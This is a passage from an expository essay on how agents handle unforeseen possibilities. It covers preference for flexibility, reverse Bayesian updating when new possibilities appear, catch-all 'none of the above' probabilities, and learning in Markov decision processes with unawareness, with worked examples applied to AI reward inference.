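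Her ranking doesn't determine the list, though. We could instead use three states in which a is worth 1, 0 and 1, and b is worth 0, 1 and 1. Each post alone is then worth 2 and the menu with both is worth 3, so the ranking is the same as before. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, use richer menus, which make the set of possible future preferences essentially unique. They also allow for contingencies in which a person would rather commit than keep a choice open.

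Economists, including Kreps himself in 1992, have interpreted these states as unforeseen contingencies. Nehring (1999) refers to "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". The interpretation fits a typist who insists on a right to transfer but can't say what might go wrong, because her choice shows that she expects something might.

However, the typist in the model acts as if she had coherent beliefs about all the ways she might later rank the posts. She needn't know what would cause each change, but she must allow for how it would affect her preferences, much as in Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem. If she is certain of state 1, she sees no added value in the right to choose later over simply having post a, so she won't pay for that right even if state 2 occurs.

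A designer can make an agent value flexibility without relying on the agent to anticipate anything. Attainable utility preservation does this by using auxiliary goals in place of subjective states.

### Revising beliefs when a possibility appears

Once somebody names a missing possibility, an agent has to fit it in with everything it already believes, and ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for this. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for enlarging the space, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged:

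P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

When an agent discovers a new possibility, one rule is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose an agent gives two explanations probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and then someone suggests a third, which it gives 0.2. The first two share the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio of three to one, so their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.2. If evidence later rules out the third explanation, ordinary updating restores 0.75 and 0.25. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the third explanation should initially get.

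Karni and Vierø build their states from acts and consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts with two possible consequences make four states. Discovering a third act splits each state in two, according to the new act's consequence, for a total of eight. Discovering a third consequence instead leaves the original four states unchanged and adds five more.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson accept in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule often gives sensible answers. For example, realising that tonight's film at the local cinema might be a drama needn't affect your view of whether it is in French or German. But they give three cases in which a new possibility should change the old ratios.

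Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity, but they did have opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Einstein's theory gave them a reason to change their relative confidence in the possible answers.

In another example, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house. The observer becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the observer had not considered. An affair now seems less likely to the observer, relative to an innocent friendship.

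In the last example, again at the cinema, you have been wondering whether the film is a thriller or a comedy, and you now realise that the language could be easy or difficult to follow. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you had thought the two genres equally likely. You now give easy language a 90% probability, and think that a thriller is 70% likely if the language is easy and 30% if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Merely noticing a distinction you had overlooked has moved the ratio of thriller to comedy from one to one to almost two to one.

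A defender of the rule might reply that you already knew about the owner and were just correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have made the inference before it occurred to you that language varies in difficulty. The defender could also say that the change happens in two steps, with the ratios staying fixed while awareness grows and changing only when you learn something afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that you could learn from. Even if the two-step defence works, a designer would still have to specify the second step.

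Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, which keeps fixed only the agent's beliefs conditional on the old possibilities. The language example violates this too, because the easy and difficult films together make up the films you were already considering. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the principle holds when a discovery adds a possibility that the old ones excluded. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosen the original rule differently, by letting a discovery rule out states that had seemed possible.

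The dispute matters for any agent that learns a missing feature from people. Suppose the staffing system starts with two equally likely explanations for a typist's resignation, poor work and low pay. Her supervisor gave her a bad rating, to which the system assigns three times the probability if her work was poor, so the probabilities of the two explanations become 75% and 25%. In 1975 the designer adds harassment, with a probability of 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probability of poor work falls to 60% and that of low pay to 20%.

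But if supervisors criticise the work of women who refuse their sexual advances, as Kate Harps's boss did, a bad rating is poor evidence of bad typing. A system that disregarded the rating would give the two old explanations 40% each. A system that kept the old ratio would also keep a mistake it made because harassment was not among its possible explanations.

### Putting a number on "none of the above"

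In the 2013 model, the decision maker always believes that her current list is complete, however often it has grown before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) lets her expect further discoveries by adding an abstract consequence, x, which means "none of the above". With two acts and two known consequences, there are now nine states. She can describe four of them fully, and in the other five at least one act leads to x.

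Karni and Vierø define a decision maker's probabilities by the bets she would accept, and they require that people can settle every bet afterwards. A bet that pays $100 if either of two acts leads to an outcome not on her list meets this requirement, even though nobody can describe that outcome when the bet is made. The odds she accepts on this bet show how likely she thinks such an outcome is.

When she discovers a new consequence, the nine states become 16. The relative probabilities of the four states she could already describe stay the same, and so do those of the five groups of states that replace the other five. The probability she gives to further discoveries may go up or down. Each time explorers mapped an unknown region of the Earth, less remained to discover, so they had reason to expect fewer further discoveries. But the discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions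 and raised many new ones, so a biologist might reasonably have concluded that more remained unknown than she had thought.

A value for x is harder to define. A bet that pays x makes no sense if nothing new turns up, because there is nothing to pay. Karni and Vierø therefore add bets that pay "whatever we discover", but only in states where we discover something. A person's choices among these bets reveal the value she puts on the unknown. That value is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her.

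Their example is a voyage from Spain to India. The familiar route goes round the Cape of Good Hope, and the captain believes that her ship will either reach India that way or sink. Nobody has tried sailing west, which might lead to something she can't imagine. Suppose a safe arrival is worth 100 and a shipwreck 0. The familiar route succeeds 90% of the time, so it is worth 90. The western route has a 75% chance of success, a 5% chance of shipwreck and a 20% chance of the unknown, so it is worth 75 + 0.2u, where u is the value of the unknown. The captain should sail west only if u is above 75.

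In Karni and Vierø's theory, u summarises the captain's attitude to the unknown and is not an estimate of what lies to the west. An economist can infer u from her choices, but the designer of a new agent has no such choices to work from and must pick a number. The agent stays on the familiar route if u is 50 and sails west if u is 90, and no evidence about India or the Cape can show the designer which value is right.

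Past experience is a somewhat better guide to the probability of x than to its value. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which the probability of a catch-all depends on how often the agent's awareness has proved limited before. For example, a designer who had to add a feature after 3 of her last 10 projects might start the next agent with a 30% probability that something is missing. This works only if the projects are similar and people noticed the earlier omissions.

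Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt about catch-alls. To understand "something else", an agent would seem to need the complete set of possibilities, so that it could subtract the ones it can describe, but it has no access to that set. They accept that an agent may be able to entertain a catch-all, since people often have beliefs about things they can describe only vaguely, but they deny that rationality obviously requires one.

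A catch-all in reward inference also needs a likelihood. Suppose the coffee robot adds the hypothesis "the person cares about something I haven't listed". To update this hypothesis after a push, the robot needs the probability that such a person would choose each of the three paths. Giving each path a probability of one third has the same effect as setting β to zero, which the robot did when it tested whether its features explained the person's behaviour. That test therefore already includes a simple catch-all, one that treats all paths as equally likely. To make some paths more likely than others, the designer has to decide which actions are most likely to lead to the unknown, and like the captain, she may assume that the familiar ones are safe.

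The requirement that people can settle every bet also limits what x can cover. If someone had bet in 1970 that some typist would leave her post for a reason not on the employer's list, Carmita Wood's resignation should have won the bet, but an official would have found "personal reasons" on the form and ruled that it had lost. Karni and Vierø's decision maker recognises a new consequence when it occurs, whereas people can live with an unarticulated one for years without recognising it.

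### Agents that discover actions and variables

Some computer scientists have formulated unawareness as learning problems with guarantees. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), Halpern, Rong and Saxena model a decision maker who starts out unaware of some actions and can spend time exploring to find them. An MDP, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.

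Suppose there is one useful action left to discover. Let D(1, t) be the chance that the agent finds it on step t of its exploration, given that the earlier steps failed. Halpern and colleagues prove that some algorithm can learn to act near-optimally if:

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

If the sum is finite, there are problems of this kind where every algorithm has some chance of never finding the action. Three patterns show the difference:

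| Chance of success on step t | Sum | Chance of missing the action after 99 steps | Chance of never finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Infinite | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | About 0.64 | 50.5% | 50% |

In the last row, the agent's chance of discovering the action at each step falls so quickly that even unlimited exploration gives it only a 50% chance of ever finding it. Learning can also be slow when the sum is infinite. To reduce the chance of missing the action to one in a million, an agent needs 132 steps in the first row but 999,999 in the second. Halpern and colleagues prove that the speed of the best algorithm depends on how quickly the sum grows.

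This is one of the few precise conditions under which an agent can overcome its own unawareness, but a designer can't easily check it, because she would have to know how hard it is to find an action that nobody has thought of. The agent is also assumed to be unaware only of actions, with rewards that already account for everything that matters. By exploring, a staffing system might discover that it could let typists refuse a post, but it would still judge that policy by its existing reward.

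*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that can add new variables to its description of the world. A factored process describes each state by a list of variables and records which ones influence which, so the agent doesn't have to learn about each state separately. This matters because 20 yes-or-no variables give more than a million states. The agent starts without some of the factors that are critical to success, and an expert helps it learn about them. Innes and Lascarides report that it can learn optimal behaviour in small and large problems.

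Innes and Lascarides' agent adds to its vocabulary as it learns, which neither Choi and Kim's prior nor ordinary Bayesian updating allows. However, the expert must be aware of the missing factor and able to communicate it. Innes and Lascarides plan to relax some of their assumptions about the expert and let it give more expressive advice.
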